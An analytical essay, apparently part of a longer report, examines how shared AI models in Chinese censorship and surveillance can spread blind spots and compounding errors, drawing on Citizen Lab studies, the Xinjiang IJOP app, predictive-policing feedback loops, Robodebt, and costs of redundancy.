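Chinese platforms used to rely heavily on lists of banned words, and each company was largely responsible for its own. Some apps kept their lists on users' devices, where outsiders could extract them. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, did much of this work. Its *China Chats* (2013) followed two chat programs, TOM-Skype and Sina UC, for more than a year and a half. Their lists contained 4,256 different keywords, and only 138 of them (3.2%) appeared in both programs' lists.

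Later studies found the same pattern on other kinds of platform. In *Every Rose Has Its Thorn*, Knockel, Crete-Nishihata and colleagues collected 17,547 keywords from four video platforms in 2015 and found little overlap between companies. The exception was GuaGua, whose founders had previously worked on Sina UC. Its list was an almost exact copy of one used in Sina UC in about 2004, with a single keyword added. According to the Open Technology Fund, Citizen Lab's *Harmonized Histories?* (2016) also found different lists on three live-streaming apps, among 19,464 keywords.

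The companies themselves seem to have decided much of what to block, rather than getting different orders from local officials. Citizen Lab's *Keyword Censorship in Chinese Mobile Games* (2017) used more than 200 games and 180,000 keywords to test what predicted whether two games had similar lists. Only having the same developer or publisher did so consistently. Company location, type of game and approval date did not.

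Citizen Lab's *Missing Links* (2023), the largest comparison of search services, covered eight platforms, including Baidu, Weibo and Microsoft's Bing. It found 60,774 keyword combinations that made at least one platform hide or restrict its results. In a separate test of 18,863 well-known people's names, at least one platform censored 1,054 of them. Weibo censored the most names, but its 474 were fewer than half of that total. Platforms censored some names by accident. Weibo restricted results for the Polish violinist Henryk Wieniawski because his name in Chinese contains the characters for "Winnie", and people mock Xi Jinping by comparing him to Winnie the Pooh.

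These figures make the old system look more diverse than it was. Two companies could block different spellings of the same politician's name and have no keywords in common, and Knockel and colleagues found that all four video platforms focused on similar topics. More importantly, a word list blocks only what is on it. The companies differed in which known phrases they blocked and how quickly they added new ones, but a completely new phrase would get past all of their lists.

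### What language models changed

A large language model can sort posts into categories by following a platform's written instructions, without a word list or a numerical score. China Media Project's *China's AI Content Dragnet* (2025) describes a leaked dataset that shows how this works. Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter NetAskari, found the dataset on an unsecured server linked to Baidu. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) gives the dataset's size as 300 gigabytes and 133,000 pieces of content.

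Every article in the dataset came with the same instruction, which told a language model to act as a meticulous annotator and sort the article into one of 38 categories for monitoring public opinion. The instruction gave the highest priority to military affairs, "social developments" and current affairs. The social category included "livelihood contradictions", which would presumably cover Lin's dispute over compensation.

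China Media Project couldn't confirm whether the dataset came from Baidu or whether regulators had chosen its categories. The dataset's purpose is also unclear. Monitoring public opinion can mean deleting posts, but it can also mean telling officials what people are discussing, so the dataset doesn't prove that a language model was removing anything.

It does suggest two ways for platforms to share blind spots without sharing a model. The first is using the same instruction, which can be pasted into either Ernie or DeepSeek. If its categories don't cover some new kind of dissent, both models may label it as something harmless. The second is using the same training data. Sorting articles like this is a common way to produce labelled examples for training another model, and Chinese state television reported in 2025 that machines now do about 60% of such labelling. If a large model labelled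 Lin's slang phrase as shopping news, smaller models trained on those labels would learn the same mistake, even if different companies built them.

The articles in the dataset also dated from roughly February to December 2024. A model trained only on them would have no examples of a phrase that people started using in 2025.

Large companies still make very different choices about what to block. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) tested five Chinese chatbots in March 2025 for filters outside the model that stop a question or delete an answer. They asked 80 sensitive questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, 240 in all, and repeated each five times. Baidu's chatbot blocked 186 of the 240 questions at least once, Moonshot's Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Alibaba's Qwen 62 and ByteDance's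 Doubao 14.

These numbers don't mean that Doubao spoke freely about the other 226, because a model can also refuse or give the official line without any filter. The filters agreed on some of the oldest taboos. All of the services except Baidu's stopped a question about Tiananmen Square in 1989 before the model could answer it, in both forms of Chinese. (Baidu's chatbot did most of its blocking at a later stage.)

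Ablove and colleagues also found that filters on chatbot answers were inconsistent. Of 349 questions that led to a deleted answer, only 29 did so in all five attempts. A chatbot words its answer differently each time, so the filter checks different text. The text of a social media post stays the same, so copies of a scoring model would treat it much more consistently.

Smaller companies are more likely to end up with the same filter. Citizen Lab noted that many were reluctant to build their own word lists and used whatever was easily available, and that programmers sometimes took lists with them to new jobs. Smaller firms can now buy ready-made censorship platforms from Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, according to StratNews Global, and Ryan and colleagues found that this market has made compliance easier and cheaper. The seller of a rented filter can also keep it current for every customer,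 whereas a copied word list went out of date unless its new owner maintained it.

Offices that monitor a minority language might all depend on the same model, because there is much less commercial demand for a model that reads a language like Tibetan than for one that reads Mandarin. StratNews Global reports that the Chinese state has funded language models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean to monitor what people say in those languages. Demand for such monitoring may be growing. A law on ethnic unity that took effect in 2026 reaches into schools and homes, and *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* (Lopez and Ottinger, 2026) argues that only AI can realistically provide the labour to enforce a law that broad.

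### Blank paper

In November 2022, people in several Chinese cities protested against Covid lockdowns by holding up blank sheets of paper. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that the sheets signalled dissent without containing any forbidden text. A filter that searches for banned words finds none on a blank sheet, whichever company's list it uses. An image model that looks at one photograph in isolation may find only a person holding paper, as in millions of harmless photographs. People understood the sheets because they knew what was happening that week and what they weren't allowed to write.

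The protests don't show how well any particular censorship model worked. People held up the blank sheets in the street, where platforms had no control, and there seem to be no published figures on how platforms' software scored the photographs. The government announced a sweeping relaxation of its Covid rules on 7 December, amid economic strain as well as protests, but the blank sheets didn't protect protesters from the police, who detained or pressured some of them.

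A blank sheet might also be less effective against newer software. The Insider reports that Chinese street cameras now send an alert when someone unfolds a poster or banner, before the software has read what is on it. Such a camera would react to a blank banner, but also to a shop's advertisement. A model that used information about the crowd, the place and other posts from the same evening could probably tell whether a blank sheet was a protest.

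But that would only fix the problem for a symbol that is already famous. Protesters chose blank paper because it contained nothing the censors had banned, and their next symbol would presumably also be something current models treat as ordinary.

### One discovery and one repair

The case against a shared model is that once one person finds a way past the filter, others can use it too. Suppose Lin finds by accident that her slang phrase gets past a platform's filter. If every other platform runs the same model with the same settings, she and anyone who learns the phrase from her can post it anywhere without further experimenting.

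Her discovery would still work on some services if their models were built separately, because different models make many of the same mistakes. If each model misses 5% of banned posts and their errors have a correlation of 0.39, as in Kohli's study of nine models, a post that gets past one has about a 42% chance of getting past another (0.05 + 0.39 × 0.95). The phrase would work on all 1,000 services if they shared one model, but on only about 420 if each used a different one.

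The most convincing reply is that censors can spread a fix just as easily. Once the company that runs the filter learns what the phrase means, it can add a rule for every customer within minutes. If each of the 420 services had its own filter, someone at each one would have to notice the phrase and add a rule.

A rule can block a specific phrase, but some blind spots are too broad for a rule to fix. A rule against blank paper would also block photographs of homework and office supplies, so the company might have to retrain the model to tell from context which images to block. Retraining takes longer than adding a rule, and regulation could add to the delay. Since March 2022 China has required major platforms with influence over public opinion to register details of their recommendation algorithms and to update the registration when the algorithms change. Anastasopoulos and Lian say that major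 updates can trigger security reviews. Those rules might not cover a moderation model, but a company could well be cautious about changing a model that controls what the whole country can post.

A better model may also not need the repair. The Insider describes Chinese models that, unlike word lists, can interpret context and sarcasm. Lin's phrase might be new to such a model, but the model could still detect that she was complaining about the district office, had attached a photograph of eleven neighbours outside it, and had named a day. This is a strong argument for replacing word lists with one good model, which could recognise many new phrases that every list would have missed.

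A censorship model wouldn't recognise every post written to evade it. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that people change how they write once they know what the software looks for, so models trained on old posts keep falling behind. As models improve, people will probably have to rely more on shared knowledge that isn't in the post. Such messages are harder for a model to detect but also harder for strangers to understand, which limits how many people they can bring together.

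Local settings only partly make up for a shared blind spot. Two platforms that rent the same filter can add different banned words, and one might already block Lin's phrase. But different thresholds wouldn't stop her post when the shared model gives it a score of 0.05.

Human reviewers could catch what the model misses, but they usually see only the posts it classifies with low confidence. In a blind spot, the model misclassifies posts with high confidence, so those posts never reach the reviewers. To find these errors, a platform would have to check a random sample of the posts it has already published.

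Suppose a platform publishes 10 million posts a day and reviewers check 1,000 of them. They will see Lin's phrase about once every 20 days if 500 posts a day contain it, and about five times a day if 50,000 do. A small group could therefore use the phrase for weeks before a reviewer saw it, while a phrase that was gathering large crowds would probably attract attention on the first day, if the reviewers understood it. Police, informers and ordinary users could also report it sooner.

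### How long the gap stays open

A simple measure of exposure is the number of services with the gap multiplied by the time each takes to repair it. The table compares 1,000 services that share a model with 1,000 that each have their own model. The figure of 420 comes from the calculation above, and the repair times are assumptions.

| Arrangement and repair | Services with the gap | Days to repair | Exposure in service-days |
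|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model, new rule | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Separate models, new rule on each | 420 | 10 | 4,200 |
| Shared model, retraining | 1,000 | 30 | 30,000 |
| Separate models, retraining of each | 420 | 30 | 12,600 |

By this measure, the shared model does better if repairing it takes less than 42% as long as repairing a separate model does on average. That seems likely when the blind spot is a new phrase and less likely when the repair requires retraining, which takes a similar time whether a company has one customer or a thousand.

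The old word lists give some evidence of how quickly separate companies react. Knockel and colleagues checked for updates every hour for months in 2015. The video platform YY changed its largest list 21 times in 99 days, mostly to deal with online scams. Its competitor 9158 changed its chat list eight times in 82 days, Sina Show made no changes in 67 days, and GuaGua's software had no way to download a new list. Prosecutors charged Zhou Yongkang, the former head of China's security services, with corruption on 3 April that year, but 9158 didn't add his name until 6 May. Citizen Lab had also found that the two chat programs sometimes reacted to an event within a day and sometimes took weeks or months.

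An average of ten days for separate services may therefore be optimistic. But a company that updated its blocklist late wasn't necessarily slow to fix a gap, since it might have seen no need to block Zhou's name until someone told it to. Companies also have much better tools today than they had in 2015.

The one-day figure for the shared model could also be too low, because the repair can't start until someone notices the problem. Sharing a model can make that happen sooner. If staff at each of 1,000 services have a 1% chance per day of spotting the phrase, a service working alone will take 100 days on average to spot it, whereas at least one of the 1,000 will almost certainly spot it on the first day. Sharing helps only if staff look independently and report what they find to the company that runs the model. If they rely on the model to choose what they read, they may all miss the phrase.

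Total exposure also leaves out timing. If Lin and her neighbours want people to come on Friday and she discovers the phrase on Thursday evening, a repair on Saturday is too late, however many services it reaches. Until then, her message can get through on 1,000 services with the shared model, compared with 420 with separate filters. For a campaign that lasts months, separate filters would be better for her, because some would still let the phrase through long after a shared model had blocked it.

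## Errors that build up when one model's judgments feed the next office

A model's mistake about a person can spread because offices keep files on people and share them, whereas a mistake in censoring a post usually affects only that post. When one model both writes and reads the entries in those files, a single error can fill a file with entries that seem to confirm each other.

### How one error fills a file

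Suppose Zhao, a market trader, is waiting for a bus when Lin and her neighbours gather outside the district office.

1. The camera system wrongly flags him as a possible organiser.
2. The police send an officer to his home. A model drafts the officer's report and describes Zhao's reason for being there as unconvincing.
3. The licensing office uses a model to score applicants. The police report lowers Zhao's score, and he loses his market stall.
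4. Zhao rings the city hotline to complain. The hotline's model finds the police report and the lost licence, and classifies him as a high-risk petitioner.
5. A year later, engineers train the next version of the model on old files, with Zhao's as an example of an organiser.

The file's entries from four offices all come from one mistake about a man at a bus stop, but an official who opens the file might reasonably take them as strong evidence.

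The Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang had most of these links by 2017. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) is based on a copy of the phone app that officials used with the platform. Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineered the app.

The platform flags people for things like using an unusual amount of electricity or buying petrol for a car registered to somebody else. It then sends an officer an "investigative mission". The officer questions the person, may check their phone, and records on a form whether the police should investigate further. The platform also sends warnings to checkpoints. When a checkpoint picks someone out, the app can direct officers to collect information, hold the person for questioning or arrest them immediately.

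One false flag can also lead to flags on a whole family. The app's list of "problematic" individuals includes relatives of anyone the platform is monitoring, and even relatives of people who have opened a new phone account.

A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim spent several weeks in police detention. For a week after his release he could go anywhere, but then an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall. The police told him that they updated the list every day and that he would do better to stay at home. An official checking another person's phone number called her and accused her of lying about how long she had had it. The call frightened her into getting a new SIM card with her son's identity card, and two days later the authorities detained them both for it.

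Human Rights Watch studied the app, not the central platform, much of which seemed to run on simple if-then rules. Its findings are good evidence that flags passed into people's files and on to checkpoints, but they don't show that anyone trained a model on the results. Moscow offers evidence of another link: according to Bernard, police used the metro's face-recognition payment system to identify people who had been at earlier protests, so that they could arrest them before the next one.

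### Three flags

Flags from several offices are stronger evidence that someone is a target if the offices reached them independently. Suppose one person in 10,000 is a real target, and a model catches 99% of targets and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. In a city of a million people, the model flags 99 of the 100 targets and 9,999 innocent people, so a flagged person has about a 1% chance of being a target.

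If three independent systems with these error rates scan the city, about 97 targets and one innocent person get all three flags, so someone with three flags is about 99% likely to be a target. The odds that a person is a target start at 1 to 9,999, and each independent flag multiplies them by 99, so after three flags they are about 97 to 1.

Three copies of one model, given the same information, all flag the same 10,098 people. Each person flagged still has about a 1% chance of being a target, but an official who mistook the three flags for independent ones would put that chance at 99%.

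Different models fall between these extremes. The two middle rows of the table use the same beta distribution as the earlier estimates for four offices.

| Source of the three flags | Innocent people flagged three times | Chance that a person with three flags is a target |
|---|---|---|
| Independent systems | 1 | 99% |
| Different models, correlation of 0.1 between errors | About 210 | 32% |
| Different models, correlation of 0.39, as in Kohli's study | About 2,200 | 4% |
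| Copies of one model | 9,999 | 1% |

Even a weak correlation between offices' errors removes most of the value of their agreement. At a correlation of 0.39, four offices were still much less likely to miss a threat than copies of one model would be. But three flags on the same person are only slightly better evidence than one, because innocent people vastly outnumber targets and even a small overlap in false positives exceeds the number of true positives.

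Copies of one model can provide separate evidence if they analyze different material. A recording of Zhao telling his friends to come on Friday would add a lot to the camera alert, even if the same model processed both. A careful ministry could therefore hide earlier verdicts from each office until that office had reached its own, or mark each entry in a file with the earlier entries it relies on. Both are easy to do, but hiding verdicts conflicts with the purpose of an integrated platform, which is to show every officer everything the state has on a person.

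### Whether better AI removes the problem

Any system that gives people risk scores needs a threshold for acting on them. A low threshold overloads the police with false positives and angers the innocent, while a high one misses real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma and argue that better AI can shift the trade-off but never remove it.

The table shows a test of this for the same city of a million people, assuming that the scores of innocent people and of targets follow two bell curves of equal width.

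| Model and threshold | Targets caught, out of 100 | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, low threshold | 99.9 | 59,000 | 0.2% |
| Original model, middle threshold | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Original model, high threshold | 90 | 375 | 19% |
| Better model | 99 | 120 | 45% |

The better model's two curves are only 29% further apart, yet it makes about an eightieth as many false accusations as the original model while catching just as many targets. Real scores would probably improve less neatly, because some innocent people behave very oddly. But a better model can change the arithmetic of rare events, because the error rate is one of the inputs, so Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they write that no amount of processing power can change it. If a model wrongly flagged one innocent person in 100,000, the city would have about ten false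 alarms and 91% of flags would be right. Some trade-off would remain, but the police would hardly notice it.

Whether errors can become that rare depends on the task. Matching a face to a photograph on file has a correct answer, and the image may well be enough to find it. Predicting who will protest next month is different, because many of those who will haven't decided yet. No model could have found Lin's plans to protest in her records before the district demolished her shop, because she hadn't made any yet.

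Anastasopoulos and Lian also point to problems that don't depend on rarity. Evasion makes censorship models fall behind, and local officials falsify what goes into the system, which more computing power doesn't correct. They hide unrest when leaders want stability and invent threats when leaders want vigilance. Fear may also make the data less informative. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) quotes a paper arguing that the more a state represses people, the less their behaviour reveals, and the worse the AI trained on it will perform.

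The most promising way out of the dilemma is to add later checks, as in the three-flags example. If AI agents could investigate each of the 10,098 flagged people using new evidence, such as messages or travel records, the police could accept many false positives at the first stage and remove them later. Such agents are getting cheaper and more capable. But the later stages help only to the extent that their errors are independent of the first stage's, so a regime that runs every stage on one model loses much of the benefit.

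### Police find crime where they look for it

The last step in Zhao's case, training on old files, can carry an error into every later version of a model. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analysed a similar problem in software that decides where to send patrols.

In one model of policing, an urn holds red balls for one neighbourhood and black balls for another. Each day someone draws a ball, sends the only police officer to the matching neighbourhood, and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in. More recorded crime therefore leads to more visits, which lead to more recorded crime.

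If two neighbourhoods have equal crime, each should get half the visits. But the split settles at a random level, with odds that depend on the balls in the urn at the start. With one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely in the long run, including 95 to 5. If officers find crime on 10% of visits to one neighbourhood and 11% of visits to the other, the software eventually sends nearly every patrol to the second, although a proportionate split would be about 48 to 52.

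Ensign and colleagues ran the urn model with data from the two areas of Oakland, California, with the most recorded incidents. Based on estimates of actual drug use, the first area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but its share drifted to 100% in the simulation.

Residents' crime reports reduce this effect because they don't depend on where the police go. With equal weight on reported and discovered crimes, the study's formula gives the first Oakland area about 60% of patrols, which is fairly close to the right share. The distortion might therefore be tolerable for burglary. People planning a protest are much less likely to report it, so a model that looks for dissent depends more on what officers find.

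The study also proposes discarding more of the records from places that the police visit often. If 90% of patrols go to one of two areas, the software ignores 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other area. In simulations this brought the patrols close to the correct shares. But it relies on officers finding crime at its true rate wherever they go. An officer who has read that Zhao is an organiser is more likely to find him suspicious, and discarding records at random doesn't correct that.

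A similar loop can affect judgments about people. Suppose officers visit all 10,098 people the model flagged, and confirm 90% of the real targets but also 10% of the innocent people. The files will then list 89 real targets and 1,000 innocent people as confirmed targets. If engineers train the next model on these files, over nine-tenths of its examples of targets will be innocent people. The one target the model missed gets no visit, so the files will list that person as an ordinary resident. Buying a different model doesn't help if engineers fine-tune it on the same files.

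### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how long one automated error can last, even in a democracy. The scheme applied a fixed rule to welfare recipients to check whether the state had overpaid them. Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* points out that it wasn't an AI system.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the steps. The software took a person's income for the year from tax records, divided it equally among the 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to prove they had reported correctly. It demanded repayment from anyone who couldn't.

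Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income. The software would average the earnings over the whole year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, and flag A$13,000 as undeclared income for the 13 fortnights on benefits.

The department had good evidence of the problem before the scheme began. In 2014 it found that just over 95% of the debts it calculated by averaging differed from those that staff worked out by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). A lawyer in another department had also warned that the method might not comply with the law. Officials responded by removing any mention of averaging from a brief to the minister, and the March 2015 Cabinet paper stated that the way the government assessed income would not change.

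The Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to ifa's *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme ‘cruel and crude’*. It was drawing heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but in April 2017 the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, found that it was operating lawfully. Nine years later, the National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that one official had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet paper and another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared four other people.

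The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after its top legal adviser found that parts of the process broke the law. It later cancelled the debts. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

Australia had a free press, independent courts and an Ombudsman, and the error still lasted more than four years. A dictatorship would have fewer people able to force a correction. It might also care less about false accusations against the poor, but they would still take up its money and staff time. The Australian department had to bring in many temporary staff to handle enquiries, and the scheme never produced the savings officials had promised. A police force that chased thousands of false leads would have less time for real ones.

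### What reaches the leadership

In Australia, officials concealed a problem they knew about. A fault can also stay hidden even if nobody conceals it, when the same model writes the reports that leaders read.

Suppose a ministry measures its model's accuracy by how often officers confirm its flags. The model drafts the officers' reports, and busy officers sign 95% of those drafts unchanged. The ministry will conclude that the model is right at least 95% of the time, when it is right about 1% of the time. Missed targets won't affect the figure, because officers never visit them.

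Summaries make this worse. If the base model takes Lin's slang phrase to mean a sale, the county's weekly summary may mention unusually busy shops. The province's model combines the county summaries, and Beijing's model combines the provincial ones. A leader who compares summaries from several provinces will find that they agree, and a related model that checks them is likely to misread the phrase too. Anastasopoulos and Lian warn that leaders may mistake such measurements for knowledge, because false information looks more authoritative when a computer has processed it.

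A shared model could also help leaders learn things that officials would rather hide. During the Great Leap Forward, Beijing had nothing to check the provinces' harvest reports against. County officials have fewer chances to alter the numbers when a central model processes hotline calls directly. Leaders might well be better informed than their predecessors about familiar grievances such as unpaid wages, unless local officials stop the calls from being logged. The danger is greatest with new kinds of unrest, which the model doesn't identify.

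Leaders could audit the model by having a separate team investigate 1,000 of the flagged people from scratch, without seeing the model's verdicts. The team would find only about ten targets, and the ministry would learn that nearly all the flags were false. Missed targets are much harder to find. Even if a blind spot caused the model to miss half of the city's 100 targets, the team would have to investigate about 20,000 unflagged people to find one missed target.

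### Human review and appeal

One safeguard is to have a person check each flag before anyone acts on it. Whether this creates a bottleneck, as Anastasopoulos and Lian object, depends on how often the system produces new flags. If each of the 10,098 cases takes two hours to review, ten full-time officers could review them all in a year. If the model flagged that many new cases every week, the city would need about 525 officers.

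Reviewers can make many mistakes and still help, provided they work independently. If 1% of the people a model flags are targets, and an officer confirms 90% of the targets and 10% of the innocent people, about 8% of those the officer confirms are targets. If a second officer of the same quality examines the original evidence without knowing the first one's decision, about 45% of those both officers confirm are targets. When an officer reads only the model's page and approves it, the approval doesn't make the flagged person any more likely to be a target.

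Fear makes independent review less likely. The Xinjiang app scores officials on how well they complete their tasks, and Human Rights Watch found that the authorities there also detained officials they considered disloyal. An officer may be punished for wrongly clearing someone, but probably won't be for wrongly confirming a suspicion. Thousands of officers with that incentive will tend to make the same kind of mistake, even if each examines the evidence personally.

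Appeals can be especially useful against a shared error. If Zhao proves that he was waiting for a bus, and investigators trace the mistake to the camera system, they can correct the other entries in his file and look for the same mistake in other people's. But correcting only his file would leave the fault in the camera system. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the welfare agency alert senior officials to tribunal cases with wider legal or policy implications. It also called for a clear path to review of automated decisions, publication of the rules and algorithms behind them, and a body to audit them.

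People can't appeal effectively unless they know what they are accused of. Robodebt letters didn't explain the basis of the debts, according to UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response*, so recipients could hardly challenge them. People in Xinjiang had no formal way to find out what the platform held on them. A regime has a reason to keep such information secret, since publishing its rules would also help its opponents avoid being flagged.

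A regime could let people appeal without telling them the rules, for example through China's petition system. But a system described in a Chongqing law university's patent would score petitioners for risk, so someone who petitioned to remove a false flag could be flagged again for petitioning.

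## Redundancy: what it takes and whether a regime can afford it

The argument's fourth premise is that regimes cannot or will not build enough redundancy. They need money and chips to build it, and their willingness to do so depends largely on whom the ruler fears. A regime can run the same model at a second site, maintain a second model, keep people who could do the work by hand, or give a rival agency its own system. Each option protects against different failures, so a government could spend heavily on backups that don't cover the failure that happens.

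| Spare | Fire or power cut | Faulty update | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second site, same model | Takes over the work | Helps only if it installs updates later | No help |
| Second model | Helps only if it runs in another building | Usually takes over | Finds some missed cases, if it reads everything |
| People | Do the most urgent work | Do the most urgent work | Can find it, if they see cases the model hasn't filtered |
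| Rival agency | Keeps its own work going | Keeps going if it doesn't install the same update | Helps only if it has a different model or its own informants |

A backup model that stays idle until the main one stops running can cover an outage but not a blind spot, because nobody would know to switch to it. A second model can find the first one's blind spots only if it processes the same cases while the first is running.

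### A second site

A second site needs its own servers, a copy of the weights and an up-to-date copy of the files. The files are the hard part, because a police force that loses its weights can download DeepSeek again but has no such source for its case notes. A live copy protects the files from fire but not from a bad command, since software that deletes a file at one site will delete it at the other a moment later. The force also needs older copies that the live system can't change.

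Giving every province a full spare site would roughly double the hardware bill, but provinces could share spares. Suppose 31 provincial platforms of equal size each fail independently on 1% of days. Two spare sites would cover all failures on 99.6% of days and require about 6% more hardware. But governments neglect even backup they can afford. South Korea is rich, but only about 4% of the systems in its Daejeon data centre had standby servers.

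A spare site can stand in for any province only if all the provinces run compatible software, and the simplest way to ensure that is to use the same model everywhere. Sharing a spare site, the cheapest protection against fires, therefore encourages the standardisation that lets blind spots and faulty updates spread. Provinces would also have to send police files to a site they don't control, and Chinese ministries already resist sharing data.

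### A second model

Running two models of similar size on every case roughly doubles the running cost. For text, that cost is small to begin with. Suppose a platform receives 10 million posts a day, and each takes 500 tokens including the model's instructions. DeepSeek's R1 uses about 37 billion of its weights for each token, and does a multiplication and an addition with each weight. A day's posts therefore take about

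10,000,000 × 500 × 2 × 37 billion ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁰ operations.

An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it achieves 30% of that in practice, fourteen H100s could read everything on the platform. Tripling that number to handle busy periods means a second model would need 42 chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, and a country under sanctions, such as Iran, could probably obtain 42.

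Video takes much more computing. A model that used as much computing per token would need about 7,000 H100s to process one picture every ten seconds from each of the roughly 290,000 cameras linked to Pudong's City Brain, at 1,000 tokens per picture. That is 9% of Horinger's computing capacity for a single district. Police can use much smaller models for most video, but running a second large model on video from every street would be a serious expense even for China.

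One way to give local offices a spare model is to put a second R1 server in every Chinese county. That would take as many chips as the first set of servers, about 1.5% of Huawei's estimated production for 2026. A county could also run the spare model on its existing server. An eight-chip server running R1 has about 350 gigabytes of memory left, and a Qwen model with 32 billion weights needs about 32 gigabytes. The smaller model would be less capable and would stop in the same power cut, but it wouldn't have all the same blind spots as R1.

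The cheapest arrangement is to have the second model check only what the first has flagged. If the first flags 1% of posts, this adds about 1% to the running cost. The second model can clear some people whom the first wrongly flagged. But it can't find anything the first missed, such as Lin's post about Friday's gathering, because it never receives those posts.

For another 1% in costs, the second model could reread a random 1% of the posts the first one passed. If 500 posts a day contained Lin's phrase, the sample would include about five of them. With errors as correlated as in Kohli's study, there is about a 58% chance that the second model would understand a phrase the first had missed. If the two models also disagreed on 1% of the sample for unrelated reasons, reviewers would have to find those five posts among about 1,000 others, which is tedious but possible. The sample wouldn't stop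 most of the posts, but it could reveal the blind spot on the first day. A regime can therefore have a reasonable chance of discovering a blind spot by spending about 2% more, instead of doubling its costs.

### People who could take over

Human reviewers have much less in common with the model than any other model does, but they cost far more. A reviewer who spends half a minute on each post can read about 1,000 in a working day, so the platform would need 10,000 reviewers to do the work of those fourteen chips. At an assumed 80,000 yuan a year each, they would cost 800 million yuan a year. No company would keep that many people idle, so a realistic backup would be a smaller staff who normally do other work and can take over the urgent cases.

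China has an enormous staff of this kind. In *The Sentinel State* (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei argues that Chinese surveillance depends more on the Communist Party's organisation and labour than on technology, and estimates that perhaps 1% of the population serve as informants. Liu (2021), in *Old Regime, New Tech*, makes a similar case about the pandemic. The health codes were cheap, and a shop could print its code on half a sheet of paper, but enforcing them took the staff of 8,000 neighbourhood offices, 100,000 residents' committees and more than 500,000 village committees.

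The state has also been willing to mobilise huge numbers of people in an emergency. Within a month of an outbreak in Guangzhou in 2021, the city had deployed 60,000 police officers and over 10,000 three-person teams made up of a police officer, a medical worker and a volunteer. Nanjing carried out 40 million tests that summer and found 233 infections. The state would probably make a similar effort during an uprising, though perhaps not for long.

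Much of this labour works through the neighbourhood grid. Thornton's *Grid Meets Web* describes how cities divide neighbourhoods into cells of roughly 10,000 square metres, about the size of a large football pitch, and assign several workers to each. By the end of 2016, 93% of Chinese communities reported having such a system. A grid worker who knew Lin would have heard about her demolished shop and wouldn't have mistaken Friday's gathering for a sale.

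But the grid also depends on software. In Zhejiang province, an app collected residents' reports for a command centre, which sent orders to officials, grid managers and volunteers. In Fuzhou, one system linked the grid workers' app to video surveillance and the public hotline. If a platform like this stopped, the workers would lose their assignments and the usual way to report. They could still replace much of the surveillance, because they would know their residents and could use the phone. They could replace little of the policing, because their legal powers are weak. Thornton notes that they had no legal right to force their way into homes during the pandemic, although many behaved as if they did.

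Having many local systems doesn't guarantee a working backup. According to Liu, Chinese governments had produced almost a hundred health-code apps by March 2020. A fault in one would probably have left most of the others working, but many places didn't recognise each other's codes, so a traveller whose code failed couldn't count on using a neighbouring city's.

The bigger doubt is whether people could still do the work after years of relying on a model. If a tenth of the experienced staff leave each year and nobody replaces them, fewer than half remain after seven years. Those who stay may also lose some of their skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, followed experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths. Doctors found a growth in 28.4% of examinations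 before the AI was introduced, but in only 22.4% of those they did without it a few months after. Other changes at the clinics may explain part of the drop. But if a few months of using AI can weaken specialists' skills, an officer who has read only the model's summaries for five years may be a poor replacement for it.

Skills that depend on personal contacts are harder to rebuild than the ability to sort documents. A ministry could train new hotline staff in weeks, but an officer needs longer to gain an informant's trust. Officers would lose their skills more slowly if each office worked without the model one day a month. The office would lose about 3% of the model's working time, and the ministry would learn what officers could still do without it.

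### When a spare makes things worse

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that adding them could make the sites less secure. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces his three reasons at length.

The most mechanical problem with redundancy is that a spare can destroy what it is supposed to protect. An extra jet engine can keep a plane flying when another stops, but it can also catch fire. Sagan assumes that 40% of engine failures disable all the other engines too. If each engine failed on an unrealistically high 10% of flights, a plane would be safest with two engines. It would crash on 8.2% of flights, compared with 10% for a plane with one engine, 11.5% with three and 15.1% with four.

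A second model that only reads files and gives an opinion is unlikely to make the first one fail. One that can also change the files adds new ways for the system to fail, because it brings another update channel, another supplier and another group of administrators, any of which could corrupt the database that both models use.

Sagan also expects people to work less carefully when they think somebody else will catch their mistakes, which he calls social shirking. People may also take more risks because a backup makes them feel safer. He interprets the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger as an example of this. Managers who worried that cold weather would stop a rubber seal from working were reassured by the second seal behind it, but the cold stiffened both. A ministry could make the same mistake if it dismissed its human reviewers after adding a second model that shared the first one's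 blind spot.

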